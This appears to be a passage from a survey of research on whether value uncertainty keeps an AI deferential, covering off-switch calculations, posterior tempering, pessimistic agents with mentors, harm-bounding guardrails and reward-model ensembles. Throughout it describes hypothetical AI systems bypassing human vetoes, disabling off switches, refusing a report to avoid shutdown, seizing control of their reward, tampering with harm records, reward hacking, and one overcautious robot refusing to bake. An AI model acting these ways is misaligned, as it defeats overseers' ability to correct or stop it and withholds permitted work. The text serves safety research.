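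The household robot that sorted newspapers had ruled out the truth, that its owner wanted the papers with unfinished crosswords. Suppose it had instead given that possibility a one-in-a-million chance and could see which papers had unfinished crosswords. The hypotheses "keep them all" and "keep the crosswords" predict equally well that she will take back a paper with an unfinished crossword, but each time she leaves a paper, that is nine times as likely under "keep the crosswords". The two hypotheses are about level by the sixth paper she leaves, and after all 20 papers the robot is almost certain that she wants the crosswords.

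The rule lets the robot recover from a wrong answer but doesn't keep it unsure. A tiny probability of being wrong also isn't enough to make an AI wait for a fallible human. Suppose an AI expects an action to be worth +10, gives one chance in a million that it is harmful, and thinks the human misjudges 1% of actions. Waiting loses 0.1 on average through mistaken vetoes. Correct vetoes make up for that loss only if the harm would be at least about 100,000, or 10,000 times the benefit.

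The rule also can't help with a preference that the learner has no way to represent.

### Missing features and extra features

In 2017 simulations, Milli and colleagues examined what happens to a robot that learns from orders when its hypothesis space is too small or too large. The robot tracked either fewer or more features than the fixed set the human cared about.

A robot with missing features obeyed less than it would have with the right model, and it could earn less than a robot that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with the right model, but it still earned more than an always-obedient robot, and its advantage converged to the maximum possible. Its hypothesis space still contained the true preferences, since the irrelevant features could have a weight of zero.

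Missing features matter partly because this kind of robot never follows an order that none of its hypotheses can justify. Suppose a café robot knows only the size and strength of each coffee. The small one scores −1 on both, the medium 0 and the large 1. Whatever weights the robot gives these features, either the small or the large does at least as well as the medium. A customer who orders the medium because it is the only decaffeinated one will never get it. If the robot also tracks caffeine, some weights make her order the best choice, and the robot can follow it.

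Mistakes about the human's noise level did less damage, at least for a robot that estimates the weights by maximum likelihood, because they rescale its estimate without changing its actions. A robot that acts on the average of its posterior is optimal in theory but more vulnerable to these mistakes, because the assumed noise level determines how quickly the human's orders outweigh its prior.

Milli and colleagues also designed a three-step test for missing features. It relies on the fact that a maximum-likelihood robot follows any first order that some weights could justify.

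1. The robot obeys its first ten orders, whatever it thinks of them.
2. For each of the ten, it works out what it would have done if that had been the first order it ever received.
3. If it would have followed nearly all of them, it starts to act on its own estimate. If not, its model is probably missing something, and it goes on obeying.

In the simulations, a robot with missing features did better with the test than without it, and a robot with the right features did no worse.

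The test works less well as the hypothesis space grows. The simulated human chose among ten actions with random features. With nine or more features, a robot can find weights that make any of the ten actions the best, so it would pass the test no matter how many features it lacked. A highly capable AI would probably have thousands of features, and almost any order would look reasonable to it under some of them.

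Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features. The advice is sound for a robot's early behaviour, but the extra obedience is temporary, because the robot still learns the weights and its obedience then falls as it would with the right model. The same is true of their suggestion that the robot obey outright with a probability that declines to zero.

### Learning less from each observation

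A designer who suspects that the model is wrong can have the learner discount its evidence. Instead of multiplying the prior by the likelihood, the learner multiplies it by the likelihood raised to a power η between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the learner never learns anything.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, showed why this can help. In their example the right answer is a flat line. About half the data points lie exactly on the line at a single spot, and the others scatter around it, but the model assumes equal scatter everywhere. As data accumulated, ordinary Bayesian updating put most of its probability on ever more complicated curves, which predicted badly, even though the flat line was the hypothesis closest to the truth. So even in a simple regression,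 a posterior can fail to settle on the best-fitting hypothesis, as it is usually expected to do.

Discounting fixed the problem. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, tries several values of η and keeps the one with the smallest total expected error. To calculate that total, it goes through the data in order and predicts each point from the points before it, using hypotheses drawn from the discounted posterior. With 100 data points, it chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted well. Choosing η by Bayes' rule doesn't work, because that tends to give a value near 1.

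In value learning, a designer can get a similar effect by having the robot assume that people are less reliable than they are. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves that the robot becomes more confident when it assumes people are more reliable. If a person makes a poor choice, the likelihood of her true reward falls exponentially with the assumed reliability. In simulations, underestimating people's reliability did less harm than overestimating it.

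Discounting of this kind makes the learner slower without changing where it ends up. In the earlier example of an AI learning the value U of an action from remarks, the discounted posterior has variance

1 / (1/σ₀² + ηn/r)

Here σ₀ is the spread of the prior, n is the number of remarks and r is the variance of their errors. η appears only as a multiplier of n, so an AI with η = 0.1 needs ten times as many remarks to reach the same confidence. The AI in the example stopped waiting for the human after the fifth remark. With η = 0.1 it would stop after the 41st, which is a negligible delay for a system that can read millions of documents.

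Discounting the data more steeply as they accumulate usually doesn't stop the posterior from narrowing either. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, let the discount factor η shrink as the number of observations n grows. Under standard conditions, the posterior still closes in on the best-fitting hypothesis if η shrinks more slowly than 1/n. If η shrinks as fast as 1/n, ηn stops growing and the posterior can stay spread out indefinitely.

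Methods that choose η from the data to make good predictions are a poor guide to how much uncertainty to keep. Ray and colleagues tried several on 1,000 simulated datasets. One was Bayesian cross-validation, which scores each η by how well it predicts held-out data. When the model left out a variable, this method chose values that shrank roughly as 1/n. When the model was correct, it chose an effectively infinite η about half the time, which leaves no uncertainty. On US wage data from 1988, it always chose an effectively infinite η, even with models that left out a variable.

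*Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) explains why the choice of η is so unstable. Once the sample is moderately large, every fixed η gives almost the same predictions, so no value is clearly best. The paper also notes that discounting can't fix bad calibration caused by a wrong model.

### A discount that stops convergence

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, designed a discount that does keep the posterior wide. Their learner assumes that its data are a slightly corrupted version of data that fit its model. It therefore conditions on the uncorrupted data being close to what it saw, instead of identical. In practice this amounts to using

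η = 1 / (1 + n/α)

where α sets how much corruption the learner tolerates. The effective number of observations, ηn, can never exceed α.

In one example, experimenters ask whether an outcome has a probability of exactly one half and want to ignore errors of about 0.02, which corresponds to α = 1,250. If corruption shifts the frequency to 51%, an ordinary posterior eventually rejects one half, while the coarsened posterior continues to favour it. If the frequency is 56%, both reject it. The lasting doubt is clearly justified here because more data corrupted in the same way can't reveal what the corruption was.

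If its estimate of the action's value stays at 1, the AI in the running example waits for the human only while its variance is above 2. To keep it waiting forever, a designer would have to set α to 4 or less. However many remarks the AI then heard, it would never learn more than an ordinary learner does from four.

Such an AI also stops responding to corrections, even though its posterior stays wide. An ordinary learner that has received four remarks and a coarsened one that has received 1,000 can both have a variance of about 2. The ordinary learner moves its estimate a ninth of the way towards the next remark. The coarsened one moves about one two-thousandth of the way, because the new remark is one of about a thousand that together count as only four. If the first 1,000 remarks were misleading, people would need hundreds of corrections to change its estimate substantially.

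The problem is worse if the learner can't reweight old evidence and instead gives each new remark less weight than the last. Its total evidence stays finite only if the weights have a finite sum, which means the combined weight of all future remarks must shrink toward zero. Suppose the first remark counts in full, the second counts half, the third a quarter, and so on. After ten remarks, all later remarks combined count for about a five-hundredth of the first, so preventing convergence this way fixes the learner's opinion early.

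The designer could let old evidence fade and give new remarks full weight. The learner would then stay unsure and responsive, but it would forget what people had taught it, so they would have to keep teaching it the same things.

The designer also has to exempt vetoes from the discount, because giving them less weight can weaken deference, just as doubting human rationality can. If the AI in the example counted vetoes at a tenth of their normal weight, it would bypass the human before hearing any remarks.

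### When the sources disagree

A contradiction between kinds of evidence suggests that a learner has misunderstood at least one of them. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. A method that learns from her words infers a reward for toast, while one that learns from her choices infers a reward for cake. She may have praised toast to impress her friends, or she may be trying to eat better and failing. The learner can't tell which, so it should become less sure of what she wants.

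Bayes' rule doesn't automatically make a learner less certain when its sources disagree. It multiplies the two sources' likelihoods, on the assumption that the learner has modelled both correctly. Suppose one source puts the weight on some feature at 0 and the other puts it at 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. With a flat prior, the posterior is a bell curve centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 0.71. The learner is now more confident than either source was, even though its estimate is nearly impossible according to both. The standard deviation would have been the same if the sources had agreed.

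Krasheninnikov and colleagues set out four properties that a better combination should have:

- It should cover every reward that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other, in case each source is wrong about different features.
- It should cover the trade-offs in between. If Alice asks for the shortest flight but usually books the cheapest, she may want a flight that is neither.
- It should be informative. If both rewards lead to the same behaviour, so should most of the rewards in the combined distribution.
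- It should be balanced, so that the behaviour each source recommends is about equally likely.

Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) extends inverse reward design to two rewards. It combines the behaviour that the two rewards produce instead of averaging the rewards themselves. To draw one possible reward, it picks a random proportion, say 30%, and simulates a batch of behaviour in which 30% of the runs pursue the first reward and 70% pursue the second. It then infers the single reward that would best explain the whole batch. Repeating this many times gives a distribution over possible rewards.

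Every reward in the distribution produces a mixture of the behaviours that the two original rewards produce. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that, by Alice's true standards, following any reward in the distribution is no worse than following the worse of the two originals. MIRD is therefore informative and balanced, but it lacks the two coverage properties. A variant, MIRD-IF, starts from all the rewards that mix the sources feature by feature. It has both coverage properties and is still balanced, but it is only weakly informative.

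The 2021 experiments used a small simulated kitchen with a jar of flour. The robot could make the flour into pasta, or into dough and then cake or toast. It couldn't undo any of these steps. Its planner penalized any action that would reduce what the robot could still achieve under the rewards it considered possible. In one test, the first reward gave 3 points for cake and none for toast, the second gave 3 for toast and none for cake, and both gave 1 for pasta.

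| Method | How it combines the rewards | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Adds them into a single reward | Makes cake or toast |
| Gaussian | Puts a bell curve around their average | Leaves the flour alone |
| MIRD | Mixes the behaviour they recommend | Makes dough, then stops |
| MIRD-IF | Mixes them feature by feature first | Leaves the flour alone |

Stopping at dough is right if Alice wants either cake or toast. But the first source may be wrong about cake and the second wrong about toast, in which case pasta is her favourite and making dough has ruined it. Whether the learner should make dough in the same kitchen therefore depends on how far the designer trusts the sources where they agree. No method can both allow for the sources being wrong there and act on what they have in common, and none of the seven methods in the paper fully had all four properties.

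Too much doubt can also prevent useful work. In another test, one reward favoured cake, and the robot inferred a second reward from a cake already in the kitchen, which suggested that somebody had wanted one. Although both rewards favoured cake, the Gaussian method still gave about a 22% probability that cake was bad, and the robot refused to bake. With each of the other six methods, the robot baked the cake.

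Widening the posterior when sources conflict gives a robot good reason to pause and ask Alice, whose answer would bear directly on what it doesn't know. But the doubt lasts only as long as the conflict, and a capable AI might resolve the conflict without asking her, by working out that she praised toast to impress her friends. If all its sources share an error, they won't conflict over it, and a robot using a method built to be informative will act on the error.

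The penalty on lost options doesn't protect the off switch either, because it counts only reductions in what the robot can achieve. Disabling the switch would preserve the robot's ability to pursue every reward on its list, so the robot would usually incur no penalty.

### What extra doubt costs

Making an AI as unsure as possible has a downside, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated in a version of the off-switch game. In this version, a designer builds a robot for customers whose preferences follow a bell curve, and each customer gives the robot a noisy indication of what an action is worth to her. The designer can make the robot more uncertain by making it believe that these indications are noisier than they are, so that it gives them less weight.

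The robot was most valuable to customers when its stated uncertainty matched that of the true posterior. Uncertainty beyond that point gave it a stronger incentive to defer but made it less valuable to customers.

In the earlier table of examples, when the AI's σ was 0.5 and the human's noise level was 1, acting was worth 1 and waiting was worth 0.77. If the designer inflates σ to 2, the AI calculates that waiting is worth 1.21, so it waits. If the narrower belief was correct, the human gets only 0.77, a loss of 0.23 compared with acting.

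The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. With more options, the best one tends to have a higher expected value, so the designer has to inflate the robot's uncertainty further before it will wait, and each mistaken veto loses more value. In the extreme case, a robot with no idea what a customer wants can't tell which action to propose to her, and her veto can stop a poor proposal but not replace it with a better one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that oversight may be harder to maintain as an AI's decisions become more complex.

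These calculations compare the inflated belief with a posterior from a correct model. A learner with a faulty model is often overconfident, so some inflation would bring it closer to the uncertainty its evidence justifies, and people might benefit. But the designer would need to know how faulty the model was. The worst case Hong and colleagues constructed shows that even when a model looks nearly right, the designer has little basis for deciding how much doubt to add.

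## Can a cautious decision rule stand in for lasting uncertainty?

Even if a designer can't stop a learner's beliefs from narrowing, they can change how the learner acts on its remaining uncertainty. An ordinary planner averages over its hypotheses, so it multiplies the harm of a disaster with a 1% chance by 0.01. A worst-case planner, like the cautious robot in Lavaland, judges each plan by the least favourable hypothesis it still considers possible, so the same 1% chance can be enough to reject a plan. Other cautious rules fall between these two, and under some, the AI also asks a human when that looks better than relying on its own worst-case plan.

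### Caution alone gives no reason to wait

In the off-switch game, worst-case planning makes an AI less willing to wait for a human. The AI in the earlier tables has an average estimate of 1 for the action's value, and its overseer has a noise level of 1. A bell curve gives some probability to every value, however bad, so the AI needs a cut-off. In this example, it keeps the most probable values until they cover 95% or 99% of its posterior, and ignores the rest.

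| AI's uncertainty, σ | Share covered | Worst case if it acts at once | Worst case if it waits | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | −2.92 | −0.28 | Switches itself off |
| 0.5 | 99% | −0.29 | −0.12 | Switches itself off |
| 0.5 | 95% | +0.02 | +0.01 | Acts at once |

Switching off is always worth 0. The AI in the first row would wait for the human if it averaged over the possible values of its action, but it never waits if it plans for the worst case. If the worst possible value is negative, switching off avoids the risk that the human allows a harmful action. If the worst possible value is positive, waiting only adds the risk that she stops a good one. If she never made mistakes, waiting would be as good as the better of acting and switching off, but never better.

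The cut-off also makes the caution temporary. In the earlier example of an AI learning from remarks, an ordinary planner bypassed the human after the fifth remark. A worst-case planner that covers 99% of its posterior would still switch itself off after 102 remarks, but would act without her from the 103rd on.

### An AI that would rather not know

The original off-switch argument rests on I. J. Good's theorem about free information, which compares two averages:

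average over possible answers of (value of the best option after that answer) ≥ value of the best option now

The inequality holds because the AI could ignore every answer and do what it would have done anyway, so choosing afresh after each answer can only help. The theorem assumes that asking changes only the AI's beliefs, but Neth points out that a proposal might change what Alice wants. The theorem also doesn't cover a cautious AI, because such an AI doesn't rank its options by their average value.

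One of the cautious rules Neth considers is risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak has argued fits many people's preferences better than averaging does. An AI using this rule starts with the value of the worst possible outcome, then adds each possible improvement multiplied by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. If the function squares that chance, a 50% chance of an improvement adds only 25% of the improvement's value.

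Suppose an AI that uses the square runs a town's water supply. Carrying on as usual has a known value of 0. Shutting down for an overhaul is worth +10 if the AI's settings are faulty and −10 if they aren't, because the outage does harm. The AI thinks a fault is 20% likely. An engineer has tested the settings and will report her findings for free, but her report is wrong 5% of the time.

| Plan | Average value | Risk-weighted value |
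|---|---|---|
| Carry on without the report | 0 | 0 |
| Shut down without the report | −6 | −9.2 |
| Hear the report, then decide | +1.5 | −0.42 |

An AI that averages would hear the report. The cautious AI refuses it and keeps running. It can foresee that a report of a fault would make it 83% sure of one, and that it would then rate shutting down at +3.65 and do so. Before the report, hearing it means a 4% chance of a needless outage, a 19% chance of a useful one and a 77% chance of no change. The risk-weighted value is

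−10 + 10 × 0.96² + 10 × 0.19² = −0.42

The AI would follow the report if it heard it, so its refusal to listen amounts to a refusal to defer. In the off-switch game, caution pushed the AI towards switching itself off because that option carried no risk. Here the shutdown is the risky option, so caution makes the AI avoid the person who might persuade it to shut down.

An AI that averages can also refuse free information if it doubts its own reasoning. If the AI in this example thought there was more than a one-in-six chance that it would interpret the report as meaning the opposite, it would do better on average not to hear the report. Neth expects advanced AI to have some such doubt, partly because exact Bayesian updating is too hard to compute in general. He adds that any chance of failing to update correctly, however small, makes refusing information the best choice in some situation.

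Even an AI that always values learning may stop deferring if people can mislead it. Neth's hotel example needed a 1.2% chance of a misleading answer, but for any chance above zero, an AI that is confident enough will stop deferring. A designer could try to build an AI that ignores the possibility of being misled, but Neth doubts it would be much use, because many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, need an accurate model of human psychology.

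Neth concludes that proofs of deference face a dilemma. Strong assumptions about how an AI decides and learns lead to interesting guarantees, but these may not apply to real systems. Weak assumptions apply widely, but little can be proved from them.

### A pessimist with a mentor

If a cautious AI can't be relied on to value advice, its designer can build asking for advice into its decision rule. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, did this for an idealised agent that learns from rewards between 0 and 1. Each of the agent's hypotheses is a world-model that predicts its observations and rewards after any sequence of actions. The hypotheses can therefore differ on both how the world works and what the reward depends on. The agent also has a mentor, which may be a human or a policy already known to be safe.

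At each step the agent does the following:

1. It ranks its world-models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a fixed share, c, of the posterior.
2. For each possible policy, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts, and it picks the policy for which this figure is highest.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its posterior, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world.
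4. If the mentor's figure beats its own worst-case figure by more than a random margin, it lets the mentor choose the action. It also does so if its own figure is zero, because then it sees no safe option.

The agent's prior must give some probability to the true world and to the mentor's true policy, and the rewards it receives must stay above some small positive level. Cohen and Hutter don't assume that situations repeat or that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

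They prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and it can do better. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, in the long run it picks the better action more than half the time. For harder problems, they argue only informally that an agent with c at 99% should exploit any pattern more than 99% likely to be real, and they suspect that people miss such patterns very often.

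### How the agent avoids what has never happened

Their main safety result (Theorem 11) is that, for any event that has not yet happened, the agent will probably never be the first to cause it if c is close enough to 1. The mentor might still cause it when choosing on the agent's behalf. The designers don't have to describe the event or be able to recognise it, as long as a program within the agent's range of models could detect it.

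Suppose the event is that the agent disables its off switch. One of the agent's world-models, the trapdoor model, matches the true world exactly until somebody disables the switch, after which the reward is zero forever. Until then, no observation can change the odds between the trapdoor model and the true model, because they make the same predictions. If the trapdoor model started out a thousandth as probable as the truth, it stays that way. When the truth has a posterior of 90%, the trapdoor model has 0.09%, and an agent with c above 99.91% has to keep considering it. Such an agent calculates that disabling the switch could leave it with no further reward, so it does something else or, if every option looks equally bad, asks the mentor.

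The probability that the agent ever breaks the precedent by itself is at most

(1 − c) / w

where w is the prior probability of the trapdoor model. If w is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires c to be at least 99.999999%. A long period in which the mentor chooses every action would help, because evidence gathered in that time raises the probability of the true model and the trapdoor model together. But it can't change the ratio between them, which depends on how complicated the event is to describe. An elaborate catastrophe therefore takes more pessimism to rule out than a simple one, and no single value of c below 1 gives a useful bound for every event.

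The cautious decision rule protects an off switch even if the agent is sure what people want. Arbital rejected unresolvable uncertainty as a safeguard because an AI that averages over it behaves as if it had one fixed goal. Cohen and Hutter's agent doesn't average, so it can reject a plan because of a hypothesis that no evidence can rule out.

This protection is limited. It applies only to events that have never happened, so if the mentor had once disabled the switch for maintenance, that would refute the trapdoor model, and the agent could later disable the switch itself. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid an unprecedented disaster will also avoid equally simple unprecedented benefits, much as the robot in Lavaland drove around the gold. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their agent can't be built for complex environments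 because nobody can compute its posterior, and they leave practical approximations to later work.

The agent also consults people less and less. Cohen and Hutter prove (Corollary 7) that the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. As evidence accumulates, the agent's worst-case policy comes to do at least as well as the mentor would in any world that remains plausible, so the agent gains nothing by deferring. From then on it avoids new kinds of action but has almost no reason to ask for instructions. The mentor can't step in either, because in this model the mentor acts only when asked. Cohen and Hutter avoid relying on the mentor to intervene, because people may fail to recognise a disastrous plan even if they would never stumble into one themselves.

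An order to stop could still have an effect even if nobody had given one before. Obeying it and ignoring it would both be unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would rate both at zero and let the mentor decide. Once the mentor had complied a few times, only complying would have a precedent. The agent would then be cautious about ignoring the order for as long as nobody had ignored one. Unlike its habit of asking the mentor, this caution doesn't fade as the agent learns.

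Cohen and Hutter also consider whether the agent would seize control of its own reward. The agent might be unsure whether its reward reflects how satisfied its operators are or whatever number someone types at a keyboard. An agent that averages over these possibilities could gain by taking over the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent that takes both possibilities seriously would expect a takeover to leave its operators dissatisfied, and so to earn little reward in the worst case. Cohen and Hutter present this argument as informal, and say the concern about the averaging agent deserves to be taken more seriously than the reassurance about the pessimistic one.

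### Bounding the probability of harm

The same idea can be used to supervise a different AI. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) design a guardrail that estimates how likely each proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Suppose one of the guardrail's hypotheses is correct, but it isn't known which. An estimate based on the majority of hypotheses can be wrong if the correct one is outnumbered. But if the guardrail uses the highest estimate of harm from any hypothesis, its estimate can't be lower than the correct one.

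Using the highest harm estimate from a very large set of theories would block every action, so the guardrail considers only plausible theories. It ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest harm estimate among the kept theories is at least the true probability of harm at all times and for every action. A simpler bound uses only the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. This bound holds once there is enough data, but only if the observations are independent draws from a fixed source, and an agent's observations seldom are.

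The guardrails were tested in a game with ten possible actions, each with an unknown average reward. A reward above a certain threshold made the game explode, so pursuing high rewards conflicted with safety. There were 1,024 equally likely theories of the rewards. For a 95% guarantee, α would have to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005.

When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward. When α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The game clearly shows that the guarantee can reduce reward,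 but the game is tiny and the true theory was always among the 1,024.

A guardrail needs a strict threshold even when its estimate of harm is perfect. A guardrail with access to the true theory still let the agent die often when it allowed any action with up to a 10% chance of harm. If every action carried the full 10% risk, the agent would have a 93% chance of dying within a 25-step game.

Bengio and colleagues also discuss an agent that might tamper with the records of harm. The trapdoor argument applies here too, with the records in place of the off switch. A theory that predicts actual harm and a theory that predicts recorded harm make the same predictions while the records are accurate, so evidence can't distinguish them. A guardrail with a small enough α keeps both theories, and can block the first attempt at tampering if the theory of actual harm counts tampering as harmful.

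Their list of open problems includes the risk that the agent learns to find loopholes in the guardrail's estimates, and the lack of any limit on how many harmless actions the guardrail blocks. The guardrail also doesn't consult anyone, and if it rejects every action, the game ends. Stopping may be right when an AI is about to do something dangerous, but it doesn't show people what the AI has misunderstood or teach the AI what they want.

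### Measuring doubt in reward models

Developers can apply cautious rules to language models through the reward models that score their answers. A language model trained against a single score tends to learn to produce answers that score well but that people dislike, which researchers call reward hacking. If the reward model also gives an uncertainty estimate for each score, training can discount the uncertain scores.

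Work from 2026 has clarified how to measure and use this uncertainty, but much of it did not go as far as training a language model. *RewardUQ* compared four designs on base models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Two were ensembles, which train several versions of a reward model and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. The third randomly switched off parts of a single model and measured how much its score changed. The fourth was Bayesian and kept a bell-curve distribution over the weights of the model's final layer.

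No design did best in every case. The size of the base model and its earlier training mattered most. The Bayesian design and one of the ensembles, which leave the base model unchanged, did much better when that model had already learned to score answers. The gains from size shrank as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence in larger models. *RewardUQ* didn't test whether any of the designs reduces reward hacking.

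The Bayesian design's uncertainty shrinks in the same way as that of the AI learning from remarks. Each time a person compares two answers, the estimate becomes more precise for the features in which the answers differ. In the version that *RewardUQ* tested, the margin of error depends on which answers people compared, but not on which they preferred.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) have the reward model give a range for each score, and adjust the ranges on held-out examples so that about 90% contain the true score. Common training methods compare each answer with the average of a small group of answers. In their illustration, a padded, repetitive answer wrongly scores 20 and raises the group's average to 9. A good, brief answer with a score of 8 then counts as below average, and training discourages it. Their method gives answers with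 wide ranges less influence on training.

On three datasets, the new reward model made the most accurate predictions on the half of the examples where its uncertainty was lowest. On one of them, it explained 54% of the variation in human scores, compared with 53% for the best alternatives and 36% for a standard model on a random half. Pan and colleagues say in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but they report results only for these predictions. They also warn that the ranges may become unreliable during training, when the language model starts to write answers unlike those used to adjust the ranges.

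*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) trained agents in grid worlds and reports that giving less weight to uncertain rewards reduced incidents of reward hacking by 93.6%. Grid worlds offer far fewer ways to exploit a reward than language does.

The choice of cautious rule matters too. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives the usual ones from a single formula. It imagines an adversary who can make low rewards more probable but pays a price for departing from the reward model's own beliefs. If r is the uncertain reward and t is the price, the worst the adversary can do is to reduce the score to

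−t × log(average of exp(−r/t))

When t is very large, this value is the ordinary average reward. As t approaches zero, it becomes the lowest reward that the model considers possible. If the model's beliefs about the reward form a bell curve, the value is exactly the average minus the variance divided by 2t, which justifies a rule that developers had been using as a rough guide.

The variance rule can be too pessimistic, scoring an answer lower than any reward model in the ensemble does. Suppose eight out of ten reward models give an answer a score of 10 and the other two give it 0, for an average of 8. With t = 10, the formula gives 7.0 and the variance rule gives 7.1. With t = 1, the formula gives 1.6 and the variance rule gives −0.9. Variance estimates are also rough in small ensembles, with a typical error of about 71% for five models.

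### Mistakes that every model shares

The strongest evidence that cautious scoring can help language models comes from two sets of experiments in 2023. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, in place of human judges, to label training examples for ensembles of five smaller reward models, each with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The five models in an ensemble learned from the same data and differed only in their random starting points and the order of the examples.

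In one test, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each question and the ensemble of 44-million-parameter models picked the best. The chosen answers scored about 30% higher with the large judge than those picked by a single small model. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, which is roughly how often human judges disagree, the gain was about 75%. Taking the ensemble's lowest score or subtracting a penalty for variance prevented reward hacking in this test, but taking the average didn't when the labels were noisy.

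In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced reward hacking, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for straying from the original language model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, and this made the answers noticeably worse.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*, after testing ensembles on human judgements. They trained 25 reward models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Some had separate pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. Others shared their pretraining and differed only in their later training on human judgements.

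All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar examples, but they often disagreed about the answers that a language model produced after training against one of them. Models with separate pretraining disagreed more, which made them more useful together. In one test, the largest reward models were used to pick the best of many summaries, and a still larger reward model compared the picks with the original language model's summaries. The picks won 90% of the time with an ensemble of separately pretrained models, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared pretraining, and 85.3% with a single model. Taking the lowest score in an ensemble generally did worse than other ways of combining the scores, although it slightly beat averaging for the smaller models on this task.

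Eisenstein and colleagues found five kinds of reward hacking that no ensemble prevented, because every member rewarded them. A language model trained to be helpful began to write about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the human data. Models trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were twice as long and copied more of the original text. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because summaries with fewer claims tend to contain fewer errors.

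*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) has since explained this pattern with a theorem. If the reward models' errors average out, training against a growing ensemble approaches the behaviour that the true reward would produce, but if the models share a bias, it approaches the behaviour that the biased average would produce. Adding models therefore removes only their independent errors. Taking the lowest score doesn't remove the shared errors either, and the worst-case planner has the same weakness when all its hypotheses are wrong about the same thing.

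These experiments measured the quality of answers, and no language model in them had to decide whether to obey a person. When the reward models disagree, the usual rules lower the score without asking anyone which model is right. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* mentions one exception, which sends doubtful cases to a stronger language model to judge. A designer could send them to a human instead, but the human would see only the cases in which the reward models disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes a language model towards answers far from anything people have judged, where all the reward models can be wrong in the same direction. The harder an AI searches for a high score, the more likely it is to produce such answers, and the human would not be consulted when the reward models agree on them.

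## Can a learner be built never to become certain?

Permanent meta-uncertainty is a learner's doubt about its own method of inferring values, designed so that no evidence can remove it. An AI with this doubt might still consult people even if all its reward models shared a mistake.

A capable AI will resolve any doubt that evidence can resolve. A doubt will last if no evidence can change it, including an order to stop, but then the AI acts on a fixed average of the values it considers possible, as though it were certain.

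### Doubt about the inference itself

Yudkowsky would like an AI to see itself as its programmers do, as unfinished, perhaps badly designed, and in need of outside correction. According to Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, if such an AI calculated that some action had enormous value, it would doubt the calculation and show it to the programmers before acting. If it calculated what the programmers would say, it would doubt that too. The possible error "isn't just one more kind of uncertainty to be summed over".

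Ordinary uncertainty about goals doesn't produce this attitude, because the AI just averages over the possible goals. According to Arbital, if programmers tell a sufficiently advanced AI that the right goal depends on what they want, it can be expected to take them apart molecule by molecule, learn everything it can from them, and then carry on without them.

A small calculation shows what happens when an AI treats doubt about its own method of inferring values as one more hypothesis. Suppose its planned action is worth +10 if the method is sound and −30 if it is faulty, while switching itself off is worth 0. People order the AI to stop 80% of the time if the method is faulty and, by mistake, 10% of the time if it is sound. In the last row of the table, they order it to stop 10% of the time whether the method is sound or faulty.

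| The AI's doubt about its method | Acting at once | Waiting | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, and orders are evidence about it | 6.0 | 7.5 | +1.5 |
| 1%, after testing the method | 9.6 | 8.85 | −0.75 |
| 10%, and nothing is evidence about it | 6.0 | 5.4 | −0.6 |

An AI that doubts its method for learning what people want will defer at first. But it can investigate the doubt, for instance by reading its own code or by testing the method on people whose wishes it already knows. Once the doubt falls below 4%, it stops deferring.

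The designer could freeze the doubt at 10%, so that only an order to stop could change it. The AI would then wait in this example, but freezing the doubt fails when the AI thinks its plan is very good. If the action were worth more than about 27 with a sound method, the AI would expect mistaken orders to lose more value than correct ones would save, and it would act at once.

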